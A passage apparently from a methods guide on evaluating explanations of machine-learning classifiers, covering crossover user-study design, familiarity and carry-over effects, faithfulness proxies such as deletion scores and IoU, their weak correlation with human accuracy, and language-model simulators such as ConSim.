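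*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* left out random slopes because each participant gave few answers per condition. This is a sensible reason, but the paper also calls the simpler model more conservative. However, if participants differ in how much they gain, leaving out the slopes usually makes the interval too narrow.

### Which lead to report

B leads by 10 points among newcomers and by 8 points averaged over both rounds. If the explanations are for new users, the 10-point lead is the relevant figure, because nobody in round one has seen the other method. The average combines newcomers with people who already know 40% of the answers, and the system's users probably won't be such a mixture.

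However, the average is far more precise. The margins below assume 50 readers per order, 20 questions per round and r = 0.1, and treat the items as fixed.

| Result | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| B's lead in round one | 10 points | ±7 |
| B's lead averaged over rounds | 8 points | ±3 |
| Round effect | 18 points | ±3 |
| Drop in B's lead from round one to round two | 4 points | ±13 |

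Round one has only half of the answers, and differences in skill between the groups don't cancel out in it. Measuring the 10-point lead as precisely as the average would take about 640 readers instead of 100. With online workers, the team should usually make round one the main result and recruit more people. With 20 radiologists, it may have to use the average. In either case the report should include all four accuracies, as *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Dwan, Li and colleagues, 2019) recommends for medical crossover trials.

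The team must choose the main result before it sees the data, rather than test for carry-over first and discard round two only if the test is significant. That test compares the two groups' total scores over both rounds. In the example, the totals are 50 + 76 = 126 for order AB and 60 + 70 = 130 for order BA, and the difference of 4 points is the drop in B's lead between rounds. But if the BA group happened to contain better readers, its total would be higher too. The test would then be more likely to come out significant, and the team would rely on round one alone, where those better readers make B look too good.

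The statistician Peter Freeman exposed this flaw in 1989. Senn (2022), in *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure*, complained that researchers were still using the procedure more than 30 years later. The test also has little power, and with a margin of 13 points it would miss most realistic carry-over effects. Even a significant result wouldn't identify the cause, because Dwan and colleagues point out that a two-method crossover can't separate carry-over from other reasons why a method's lead changes between rounds.

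### Rescuing a survey with returning participants

Suppose a team learns after running its April survey that 20 of the 30 students also took part in March. If it assigned the methods at random in April, it can still analyse only the first exposures. The 10 newcomers gave 200 answers, equivalent to about 69 independent answers if r is 0.1. Even the accuracy of all 10 together would have a margin of error of 12 points, and a comparison between methods would be less precise. This analysis removes the familiarity effect but may leave too little data for a conclusion.

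The team should also report the results for newcomers and returning students side by side. If B leads in both groups, familiarity is less likely to have produced the ranking. The difference in overall accuracy between the groups is harder to interpret, because students who return may be keener or more able than those who don't. But the team can still compare the methods fairly within each group.

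The team can test whether B's lead differs between newcomers and returning students by including an interaction between method and earlier exposure. If the survey has two rounds, an interaction between method and round also shows whether the lead changed during the survey. With 30 students, either estimate will be very imprecise, so the team should report its confidence interval, and a non-significant interaction doesn't show that familiarity was harmless.

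A team that no longer knows which answers came from the same person can calculate the design effect for a range of plausible correlations. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation* reports this calculation for 536 students, because the records of which class each student belonged to had been lost. The effective sample size fell from about 373 at a correlation of 0.01 to about 100 at 0.10. If a survey's conclusion holds at both ends of such a range, the missing records matter little.

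Readers of a published survey have fewer options, because they can't separate first exposures from pooled averages without the original data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, examined 83 crossover trials of glaucoma treatments. Only 19% reported the first period separately, while 72% presented their data as if each treatment had gone to a different group.

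### When everyone had the same order

If all the students saw A in March and B in April, no analysis can separate the methods from the rounds. With the accuracies from the crossover example, the team would observe 50% for A and 76% for B:

observed difference = B's lead + round effect = 26 points

The 26-point difference could come entirely from B being better, or B could be 8 points better with a round effect of 18 points. B could also be 4 points worse than A if the round effect were 30 points. The regression could not estimate both effects because the columns for method and round would be identical. Testing another thousand students with the methods in the same order would only make the estimate of the 26-point difference more precise.

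The team needs new data to solve this. The best option is to recruit newcomers and randomly assign them to A or B. With fewer recruits, the team could test only B on newcomers and compare them with the March students, who were new when they saw A. This comparison is valid only if the two groups are equally able and nothing else changed between the surveys.

A fixed order is less of a problem if everyone is first tested without explanations and different people then see explanations from different methods, as in Hase and Bansal's before-and-after tests. Practice should have added about the same amount to each method's gain, so the differences between gains are more trustworthy than the gains themselves.

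### Near-perfect scores

When almost everyone answers correctly, a better explanation can raise accuracy only slightly. This ceiling effect is more likely when participants are familiar with the data. Near the ceiling, intervals around ordinary averages can also extend above 100%. *Mirror symmetry and aging* gives the example of an average accuracy of 90% with an interval from 65% to 115%.

Logistic regression keeps predicted accuracy between 0% and 100%, but it can't restore the information lost when nearly all answers are correct. Increases from 50% to 63% and from 95% to 97% both multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase, a team would need about 225 independent answers per method in the first case and about 1,500 in the second. Finding harder items during the pilot is better than removing easy ones after seeing the results.

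### Claiming that a method is no worse

A team can use a non-inferiority test to show that a cheaper explanation method works about as well as an expensive one. The team decides beforehand how much worse the cheaper method may be, say 7 points, and checks whether the confidence interval rules out a larger loss. If the cheaper method scores 2 points lower with a margin of error of 3, the loss is at most about 5 points and the method passes. With a margin of error of 7, the loss could be 9 points, so it fails. Finding no significant difference between the methods isn't enough, since a small survey can miss a large difference.

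Familiarity is especially harmful in non-inferiority tests because it shrinks the differences between methods. Method A is 10 points worse than B among newcomers but only 6 points worse in round two, so a large enough survey of returning readers would wrongly show A to be non-inferior. Items that are too easy can cause the same error through a ceiling effect. These tests therefore need newcomers and items hard enough to reveal a difference.

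### Several comparisons at once

Comparing four methods in pairs takes six tests. If the methods don't differ and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26% for six independent tests. Tests that share a method aren't independent, so this figure is only a guide. Testing newcomers, returning readers and individual classes separately raises the chance further.

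If the preregistered plan names one main comparison, the team can label the others exploratory. If several comparisons matter equally, the team can use Holm's method. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.006, 0.02 and 0.03, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three results are significant. The cruder Bonferroni correction uses 0.017 for every test, so only the first result would be significant.

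### A reporting checklist

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) and *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) both contain checklists for studies in which people evaluate language-processing systems. They ask about the participants' background and the study's statistical power, among other things. Combined with the advice for crossovers from Dwan and colleagues, they suggest that a report on label accuracy should include:

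- the exact question, the answer options, the answer key and the treatment of "cannot tell"
- how the team chose the items, and separate scores for those the model got right and wrong
- who took part, how the team recruited them and what they had seen before
- how many people had each order of methods, and how many dropped out in each round and why
- accuracy for each method in each round, along with the no-explanation baseline or other control
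- the main difference in percentage points, with a confidence interval that allows for repeated answers from the same people and to the same items
- the correlation between one person's answers, which helps the next team plan its sample
- the main comparison and exclusion rules from the preregistered plan, any departures from it and the number of other tests
- an anonymised table with one row per answer

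## Comparing label accuracy with proxy measures of faithfulness

A good user study takes weeks and needs new participants for every comparison, while a computer can score thousands of explanations overnight. Most researchers therefore evaluate explanations with proxy measures, and user studies remain rare, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* Relying on proxies would be reasonable if explanations with better proxy scores also led to higher label accuracy, but studies that compared existing explanation methods found little sign that they do. When Baer and colleagues changed only the faithfulness of an explanation, they found an effect on readers, but it was clear only for large differences in faithfulness.

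### Removing part of the input

Most proxies for faithfulness test whether the model's output depends on the features that an explanation names. DeYoung and colleagues (2020) proposed two such measures for text, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to the label it chose for the whole text:

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the selected words)

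sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(selected words alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because a prediction should weaken when the words behind it are removed. Sufficiency should be close to zero, because those words alone should be enough to produce the prediction. In the ideal case in Lee's (2022) course slides, the probability is near 1 with the important features alone and near 0 without them.

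Suppose a film review classifier gives the sentence "A slow start, but a wonderful and moving film" a 94% probability of being positive. The table compares three explanations of this prediction, with invented probabilities.

| Selected words | p without them | Comprehensiveness | p with them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| wonderful | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
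| wonderful, moving | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.95 | −0.01 |

The word *wonderful* has almost perfect sufficiency but low comprehensiveness, because *moving* keeps the prediction positive when *wonderful* is removed. Low comprehensiveness therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored a word. Longer explanations also tend to score better on both measures, so a fair comparison needs explanations of equal length.

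Post-hoc accuracy, which Chen and colleagues used alongside human accuracy, is a coarser relative of sufficiency:

post-hoc accuracy = items that keep their label when the model receives only the selected features / all items

The word *film* alone would count as a success here because the prediction is still positive at 55%, even though the probability has dropped by 39 points.

Deletion and insertion curves don't require choosing a fixed number of features. For a deletion curve, the researcher removes features one at a time, starting with the explanation's highest-ranked feature, and records p after each step. If the explanation ranks *wonderful* first and *moving* second, p goes from 0.94 to 0.86 to 0.30, an average of 0.70. If it ranks *film* first and *wonderful* second, p might go from 0.94 to 0.93 to 0.83, an average of 0.90. A lower average, called the deletion score, is better. Some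 researchers instead report the average drop from the starting value, which is 0.24 for the first ranking and 0.04 for the second. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for images, lists this version as the "area over the perturbation curve". An insertion curve starts with an empty input and adds the most important features first, so a higher average is better.

All these measures describe single predictions, but a team can adapt them to class explanations by deleting a class's keywords from every page. In the invented recipe example, the classifier relies on the footer, so deleting method B's keywords (*jump, comments, save, box*) would change most of its labels, while deleting method A's (*flour, oven, simmer, tablespoon*) would change hardly any. Method B would therefore score higher on the deletion test, although readers named the class far more often with method A's list.

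### Overlap with a known region

Other proxies compare the highlighted part of an input with the part that should matter. The most common is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

If the two regions are equally large and share half of their area, IoU is 0.5 / 1.5 = 33%. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) used IoU and two simpler measures. The pointing game counts an explanation as correct if its most strongly highlighted point lies inside a box that a person drew around the object. Weakly supervised localization counts it as correct if IoU with that box is above 50%.

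These measures are valid only if the model recognises an object from the object's own pixels, which is often not the case. If a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a faithful explanation highlights the snow and counts as a miss in the pointing game, while an unfaithful explanation that highlights the animal counts as a hit. Overlap with a human-drawn box is therefore closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

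Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the relevant region in artificial data. They then know which region determines the correct label, but they still have to check that the model uses it. High accuracy makes this likely but doesn't prove it, since the model may be using another clue that the researchers overlooked.

### Unnatural inputs and conflicting scores

A photo with a grey patch over the dog's head is unlike the images the classifier was trained on. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the missing head or the strange patch. *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (2019) dealt with this by using ROAR (remove and retrain), which masks the most important pixels and retrains the network, so that masked images are no longer unlike its training data. KAR (keep and retrain) masks the least important pixels instead. But retraining produces a different network from the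 one the explanation describes, and the new network may learn to use clues that the old one did not.

The score also depends on what replaces the missing part. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) mentions the criticism that a proxy favours explanation methods that use the same replacement internally. For example, a method that finds important pixels by turning them grey has an advantage if the proxy also turns pixels grey. Baer and colleagues add that scores can differ between predicted classes, and that two measures of faithfulness can produce conflicting results for the same explanation.

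Researchers can at least catch methods that ignore the model by replacing its trained parameters with random ones and checking whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some popular methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor its training data. They compare these methods with edge detection, which traces the outlines in any picture without a model. Such maps can look convincing because they show the object clearly.

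Language model researchers face the same difficulty when they test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached an answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tried several new measures on two models whose order was known from a separate criterion. The models differed significantly on every measure, but one measure ranked them in the wrong order. A clear difference on a proxy therefore does not guarantee that the better-scoring explanation is more faithful.

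### Masked faces

In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) tested people and a classifier on the same masked photos of angry and happy faces. Three explanation methods ranked the pixels by importance to the classifier. The plain gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Layerwise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the output back through the network layer by layer. Guided Backpropagation resembles the gradient but keeps only positive contributions.

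For each face and method, participants saw ten versions of the photo in a row, from one with only the top 5% of pixels to one with the top 60%. Each time they answered "happy", "angry" or "I don't know". With ten faces, three methods and ten versions, each of the 62 participants judged 300 images. The correct answer was the true emotion. The computed measure was the classifier's performance on the masked photos, which is a form of post-hoc accuracy.

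People did best with Guided Backpropagation, followed by LRP and then the gradient. This order was the same for most mask sizes, and the difference was largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. The methods had no stable order when ranked by the classifier's performance, and the gradient came first at some mask sizes.

Each face appeared under all three methods, and participants had seen 60% of its pixels by the end of the first series, so they could remember the emotion when it returned under another method. Each person saw the series in a random order, so each method came first, second and third about equally often, and the order should not have given any method more benefit from memory than the others.

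Under the k formula, memory that helps all methods equally shrinks the gaps between them without changing their ranking. If participants already know the emotion in none of the first series, 30% of the second and 60% of the third, the average k is 0.3, and a 20-point gap among newcomers shrinks to 14. Such familiarity can't have produced the stable ranking, and the true gaps may be larger than the published ones.

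But k may differ between methods, because people can use their memory of a face only if they recognise it behind the mask. If newcomers score 70% with a clear method and 50% with an unclear one, and k averages 0.4 and 0.2 respectively, the scores become 82% and 60%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 22. Memory can therefore shrink or widen the gaps between methods. It would reverse their ranking only if a method that is worse for newcomers made familiar faces much easier to recognise. Analysing only each person's first series for each face would settle this, and would still leave about 207 series per method (62 × 10 / 3).

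Memory can't explain the unstable machine ranking, since the classifier treats every image separately. But averaging may explain part of the difference in stability, because the human score for each masked photo combines 62 answers, while the classifier gives a single prediction. Ten faces is also a small sample for comparing three methods by the classifier's performance, so the study is better evidence that the human ranking was stable than that the machine ranking would stay unstable with a thousand faces.

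In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) got a different result for Guided Backpropagation. They randomly assigned 166 participants to see explanations from Guided Backpropagation, LIME or Grad-CAM, the heatmap method tested in HIVE. The participants' tasks included estimating an image classifier's accuracy. Guided Backpropagation did best on the computed measures, but Grad-CAM helped people most. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the methods. Some computed measures were associated with people's performance, though often in a counterintuitive way.

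Different methods may have done best in the two studies because the tasks differed. Both human scores are objective, but Biessmann and Refiano measured whether people could still recognise the emotion, while Kares and colleagues measured what people had learned about the classifier. Kares and colleagues describe Guided Backpropagation as mostly highlighting edges. A few edges can be enough to recognise a smile, but they are less useful for working out when a classifier will fail.

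### Correlations with human performance

Nguyen and colleagues calculated how closely overlap scores follow human performance on individual photos. Their 320 lay participants saw a photo, the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. One group saw only this information, and each of the other groups also saw one type of explanation.

| Explanation | Accuracy on ImageNet photos | Accuracy on dog breeds |
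|---|---|---|
| None (confidence only) | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small part of a photo that gives the predicted label the highest probability. The map of the most eye-catching object comes from a separate program that doesn't use the classifier. People did about as well with this map as with the two real explanations on ImageNet, and significantly better than with Extremal Perturbation on dogs. If people do equally well with a map that ignores the classifier, their accuracy can't depend much on faithfulness, and no good measure of faithfulness would predict it.

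For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, human accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 with overlap as measured by IoU, 0.21 as measured by the pointing game and 0.15 as measured by weakly supervised localization. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. For Extremal Perturbation, and for Grad-CAM on dogs, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

These figures probably understate the true relationship, because only about two people judged each photo with a given explanation, so its human score was usually 0%, 50% or 100%. The analysis covered only photos that the classifier had labelled correctly, and people using Grad-CAM were right about these 89% of the time. If true accuracy varied between photos with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the random error from having only two answers per photo would reduce any correlation by about 40%,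 so a true correlation of 0.36 would appear as 0.22. Even a correlation of 0.36 would be too weak to predict how well an explanation works on a particular photo.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked for familiarity by asking people before each question whether they knew the class. On ImageNet, people shown a map of the most eye-catching object were right 73% of the time on classes they said they knew and 67% on the others. This 6-point difference has a margin of error of at least 7 points, so it may be due to chance. With Grad-CAM, people were about equally accurate on both groups of classes. On dog breeds, people did no better with the breeds they said they knew. All participants had just read a definition of the class and seen three example photos, which may have made up for much of what they didn't know.

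Colin and colleagues tested whether label accuracy was linked to a deletion score. Participants studied 15 photos with the model's predictions in three sessions of five, and after each session they predicted the model's output for seven new photos. Explanations were visible only during study, which prevents label leakage because an explanation can't give away the answer to a test question. Each participant worked with only one explanation method, because Colin and colleagues thought that repeating the same questions, as Hase and Bansal had done, could bias results through learning. The study had 1,150 participants.

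They also accounted for participants' prior knowledge of the classes. For huskies and wolves, they balanced correct and incorrect predictions. To do the same with ImageNet, they chose kit foxes and red foxes, which the model often confused. The third task used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. It had no explicit control for prior knowledge, and they relied on the participants not being botanists.

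Utility is people's accuracy with explanations divided by the accuracy of a group without them, combined over the three sessions. A value of 1.20 means accuracy was 20% higher, not 20 percentage points higher. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over no explanation.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
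| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The last row is an uninformative explanation, which a survey needs as a control. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies with saliency maps, reports that people were worse at predicting the model with this map than with no explanation. That is true for two of the tasks, but on the leaves task people did slightly better with the map.

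Faithfulness, measured as 1 minus the deletion score, had a weak and possibly negative relationship with utility. On huskies and leaves, the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure. But each task included only six methods, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The results therefore rule out a near-perfect relationship, but not a moderate one.

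A better predictor of failure was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. A map can show that the model relies on a fox's ears, but not which property of the ears matters. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is why no method helped with the foxes. If so, it isn't enough for a map to be faithful and highlight the right location, because people also need to know what to look for there.

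### Proxy scores and ratings

For text, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, compared proxies with people's ratings of 15 question-answering systems. Ten systems were real, and five were simulated using correct, random or excessive answers and explanations. Each system answered questions and listed the sentences that supported its answers. The proxies measured how much this output overlapped with answers and supporting sentences that people had selected. Seventy-five online workers, five per system, each rated a system's responses to 25 questions, for example on whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was right.

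Most correlations between proxies and ratings were below 0.5. The correlation between ratings and the main score on the public ranking also fell over time and in some cases became negative. Schuff and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people optimise for it. The evidence for a decline is weak because each 12-month period covered only some of the ten real systems.

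In their study, the proxies measured agreement with human annotators and the human scores were opinions, so the results don't directly show whether faithfulness improves label accuracy. They do show that even a proxy built from human judgements can fail to predict what other people think of an explanation.

### Changing only faithfulness

Existing explanation methods differ in several ways at once. Grad-CAM produces broad patches and Guided Backpropagation produces thin lines, so a difference in human scores may come from the format. Baer and colleagues kept the format constant and varied how faithful the explanation was, which they call correctness. They also chose material for which people couldn't rely on subject knowledge.

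Participants saw a jagged curve of 200 points and predicted whether an AI would assign it to class A or class B. Each curve was a random walk with a peak (class A) or valley (class B), 30 points long, added at a random place. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar height, so people couldn't easily spot the added one. The AI was fictional, and its label always matched the added peak or valley. A coloured band marked the part of the curve that supposedly mattered, but didn't reveal the class, because a peak and a valley produced the same band.

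In the fully faithful condition, the band covered the added feature exactly, apart from some noise that made it look realistic. In the other three conditions, Baer and colleagues shifted the band sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the feature. They randomly assigned 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to one of the four conditions. Everyone answered 20 practice questions with feedback and then 20 test questions without feedback, with the band visible throughout.

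| Overlap with the true feature | Equivalent IoU | People | Accuracy | Corrected for chance | Named the true pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 38% | 14 |
| 85% | 74% | 51 | 62.5% | 25% | 17 |
| 70% | 54% | 50 | 54.4% | 9% | 4 |
| 55% | 38% | 48 | 52.5% | 5% | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 points lower with 70% overlap than with full overlap (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2) and 16.5 points lower with 55% overlap (9.0 to 24.0). The drop of 8.1 points between 85% and 70% overlap was also significant. Baer and colleagues did not correct for making five comparisons, but all three results would remain significant under Holm's method.

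The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85%, and the interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. This matters for the use of proxies because real explanation methods could plausibly differ by as much as 100% and 85% do, and a study with about 50 people per condition couldn't show whether such a difference affects readers.

Between 70% and 55%, accuracy hardly changed, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a loss of 10 points or more. They suggest that people can learn from an imperfect explanation until its errors pass some threshold. A simpler possibility is that accuracy had little room left to fall, since people were at 54.4% and guessing gives 50%. A steady decline would also flatten out near that level.

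The table's IoU values follow from the overlaps because the band and the feature were equally long. With 70% overlap, IoU is 0.7 / 1.3 = 54%, which is high enough to count as correct in weakly supervised localization, but people in that condition scored barely above chance. The threshold is meant for photos and can't simply be applied to one-dimensional curves, but the example shows that an explanation can pass a common overlap test and still be nearly useless to readers.

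Even with a perfectly placed band, many people learned nothing measurable. Twenty-three of the 51 answered at least 16 of the 20 test questions correctly, which almost nobody would manage by guessing. If the other 28 were guessing, those 23 must have averaged about 92%, since the overall average was 69%. In the 70% and 55% conditions, nobody scored above 75%. Less faithful explanations therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI. Few people scored near the 69% average, so a survey report should also show the distribution of scores.

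Baer and colleagues also asked participants what pattern the AI used. Only 14 of the 51 people with fully faithful explanations gave the right answer, peaks and valleys, and 12 of those 14 were among the 23 high scorers. Of the other 11 high scorers, 9 named a wrong pattern and 2 reported none. These 11 may have learned to use the band without being able to describe how, since the shape of a curve is hard to put into words. Forward simulation and written descriptions evidently measure different things. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with the reverse result. LRP maps helped people notice some features the network used but gave them very limited help in predicting its output.

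Participants' ratings were again a poor indicator of their accuracy. With 70% overlap, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group scored close to chance. With full overlap, 59% agreed. Ratings correlated consistently with accuracy only when the explanations were fully faithful, and even then the correlations were no higher than 0.43.

The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the badly placed bands misled people or failed to help. It also tested only one simple rule and one kind of error, a sideways shift. The supposed AI was always right, so a faithful explanation of it was also right about the task, which wouldn't be true for a recipe classifier that relies on a footer. Nobody seems to have published a replication yet.

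### Two readings of the weak correlations

One reading is that proxies leave out much of what helps people. The fox photos support this, since the maps show where to look but not what to look for. So does the group with perfectly placed bands, in which more than half of the participants scored below 80%. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) gives a similar example, in which 50 online workers used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a model. The researchers knew roughly what the answer should be from how they had trained the model. Workers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

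The other reading is that human scores are too noisy to show the benefits of faithfulness. People can recognise a dog without an explanation, remember a face from an earlier series, or find one format easier to read than another. These factors make scores vary for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, and small samples add more noise. Baer and colleagues' results support this reading, because an effect appeared once they had removed prior knowledge and differences in format.

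Both readings seem partly right. Large losses of faithfulness harm readers who have no other information, so the near-zero correlations in earlier studies don't show that faithfulness is irrelevant. But even without the blur, perfectly faithful explanations did not work for everyone, so an explanation also has to be readable.

Errors in the proxies probably weaken the correlations further. Baer and colleagues set the true overlap directly, whereas Colin and colleagues had to estimate faithfulness with a deletion score. The new experiment supports the idea that faithfulness matters, but it doesn't show that deletion scores measure it well.

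Some of the conflict may come from testing explanations for different purposes. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues) argues that researchers still don't agree on what saliency maps are meant to explain. A map that shows a developer which pixels affect the output may not help someone decide whether a label is right.

### What each measure can certify alone

| Measure | What a good score supports | What it leaves open |
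|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, deletion | The output changes when the selected features disappear | Whether the strange input caused the change, and whether people understand the explanation |
| Sufficiency, insertion, post-hoc accuracy | The selected features are enough to produce the output | Whether the model normally relies on other features too |
| Overlap with a human-drawn box | The explanation highlights the object | Whether the model uses the object |
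| Overlap with a planted region | The explanation highlights the feature that determines the label | Whether the model uses that feature, unless the team has checked |
| Label accuracy against true labels | Readers can recognise the class | Whether the explanation describes the model |
| Label accuracy against model labels, on balanced items and above a no-explanation baseline | Readers can predict the model better with the explanation | Whether they can say why, and whether they would do so in real use |

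A proxy is most useful before the survey. If deleting a class's keywords hardly changes the classifier's labels, the list is probably unfaithful or incomplete, and the team can investigate before it pays any readers. The team can't use a proxy to choose between two lists that both score well, because neither Baer and colleagues nor the correlation studies give any reason to expect a small difference in faithfulness to affect readers' answers.

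A team can test whether its proxy predicts label accuracy by adapting the experiment with the shifted band to keyword lists. It could start with eight words that strongly affect the classifier's output, then make three more lists by replacing two, four or six of them with equally common words that hardly affect it. Each list would have the same format and go to a separate group of newcomers, who would predict the model's labels on balanced pages. If accuracy falls only once four words are replaced, a proxy difference equivalent to one or two words is too small to matter for these readers and this classifier.

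## Replacing human readers with language models

Testing four keyword lists on newcomers takes four groups of people. Comparing ten explanation methods on six datasets would take sixty groups, but a language model can process all the explanations and answer all the questions overnight. Researchers call this automated simulatability, and the model that replaces the reader is called a simulator. Its score is the share of items for which it predicts the classifier's label, as in forward simulation with people. But a simulator has been trained on far more text than any survey participant has read, probably including the dataset under test, so familiarity is again a problem.

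### How ConSim works

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used language models to compare concept-based explanations of classes. A neural classifier turns each text into a long series of numbers before assigning it a class. A concept is a recurring pattern in these numbers, and its simplest description is the five words that activate it most strongly. The explanation of a class lists the concepts that count most towards it.

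One classifier sorted short biographies by profession. Its explanation for the class "dentist" contained two concepts, *dentistry, dentist, dental, tooth, teeth* and *patel, bangalore, delhi, nagar, india*. A reader could guess the first from the class name. The second suggests that the classifier associates Indian names and places with dentists, which a reader could hardly know without the explanation.

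The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers describe the task to the simulator, list the classes and show the class explanations.
2. They show it 20 texts with the classifier's labels. Some prompts also show which concepts contributed to each label, and others leave out the examples.
3. They ask it to label 20 new texts, without explanations that could give away the answers.
4. They count how often its labels match the classifier's.
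5. They repeat the test with a prompt that differs only in having no explanations, and compare the scores.

The classifier had mislabelled half of the 40 texts, the same proportion that Hase and Bansal used. Poché and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the simulator and ran more than 23,000 tests for about $7, a tenth of what the HIVE team paid for one study with 50 people.

The ranking of methods for finding concepts is based on how often each beat the others under identical conditions. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which represents each text as a sum of concepts and never subtracts any, came first. Sparse autoencoders (SAE), neural networks that describe each text with only a few active concepts, tied for second with independent component analysis (ICA). Using the classifier's individual neurons as concepts came fourth, and giving no explanation came fifth. Principal component analysis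 (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD), which compress the numbers into as few dimensions as possible, came last. The simulator therefore did better without an explanation than with one from PCA or SVD.

Two Gemini models gave similar rankings on a smaller set of tests and also ranked NMF first. The language models agreed with one another, but the study had no human participants. Poché and colleagues cited earlier work in which language models' results correlated with people's, but conceded that there is "no actual proof" that people would produce the same ranking. Explanations made no clear difference when the prompt contained the real class names, apparently because GPT-4o-mini classified the texts itself without relying on the explanations.

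### High scores from class names alone

In September 2026, Poché and a partly new team investigated this shortcut in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). They repeated the procedure with six datasets and four simulators, and added two kinds of explanation for single predictions: scores for individual words and reasons written by a language model. The ranking of concept methods stayed broadly the same. SAE, ICA and a variant of NMF beat the no-explanation prompts, while PCA and SVD stayed near the bottom.

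One prompt contained only the task description and the class names. Although it included no examples, classifier labels or explanations, simulators matched the classifier on more than 70% of the texts in several datasets. Let r be the share of correctly classified texts on which the simulator gives the classifier's label, and e the same share for misclassified texts. Because the two kinds of text are equally common:

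score = (r + e) / 2

A simulator that always gives the true label has r = 1 and e = 0, so it scores 50%. A score of 70% requires r + e = 1.4. Since r can't exceed 1, e must be at least 0.4, which means the simulator gave the same wrong label as the classifier on at least 40% of the classifier's errors.

This is probably because the classifier and the simulator tend to misclassify the same texts. Both may label a physician who often operates as a surgeon, for example, and some of the dataset's labels may be wrong. The earlier argument for balanced two-class samples relies on a reader recognising the true label equally often whether the classifier is right or wrong. If she tends to make the same mistakes as the classifier, she can score above 50% without knowing anything about the classifier. A balanced sample therefore still needs a no-explanation baseline.

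On the IMDB film reviews, by contrast, every simulator given only the class names identified the true sentiment of more than 90% of the reviews. Across all prompts, the simulators agreed with the classifier on only 45% to 53% of reviews, about what a reader would get by always giving the true label.

Explanations changed these scores very little. The table compares the scores from prompts with explanations to those from matching prompts without them. The team tested concepts in three prompts and the other two kinds of explanation in one prompt each.

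| Simulator | Concepts | Word scores | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Significantly better in all three | Significantly better | No significant difference |
| Gemma-4-12B | Significantly better in two | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Phi-4 | Significantly better in all three | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Significantly worse in two | Significantly worse | Significantly worse |

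The first three simulators mostly averaged between 64% and 68%, and concepts generally added only one to three points. Explanations lowered Llama's scores, possibly because it was the weakest simulator.

Very different explanations could produce the same score. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, SAE described dentists with words such as *Dentistry* and *teeth*, while SVD offered only words such as *Scholarship* and *Professor*, as signs that someone is not a dentist. Both methods had an average score of 71.2%. Instructing the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagreed generally lowered scores. The clearest gains were on a dataset of emotions with classes such as anger and annoyance, which are hard to tell apart without help.

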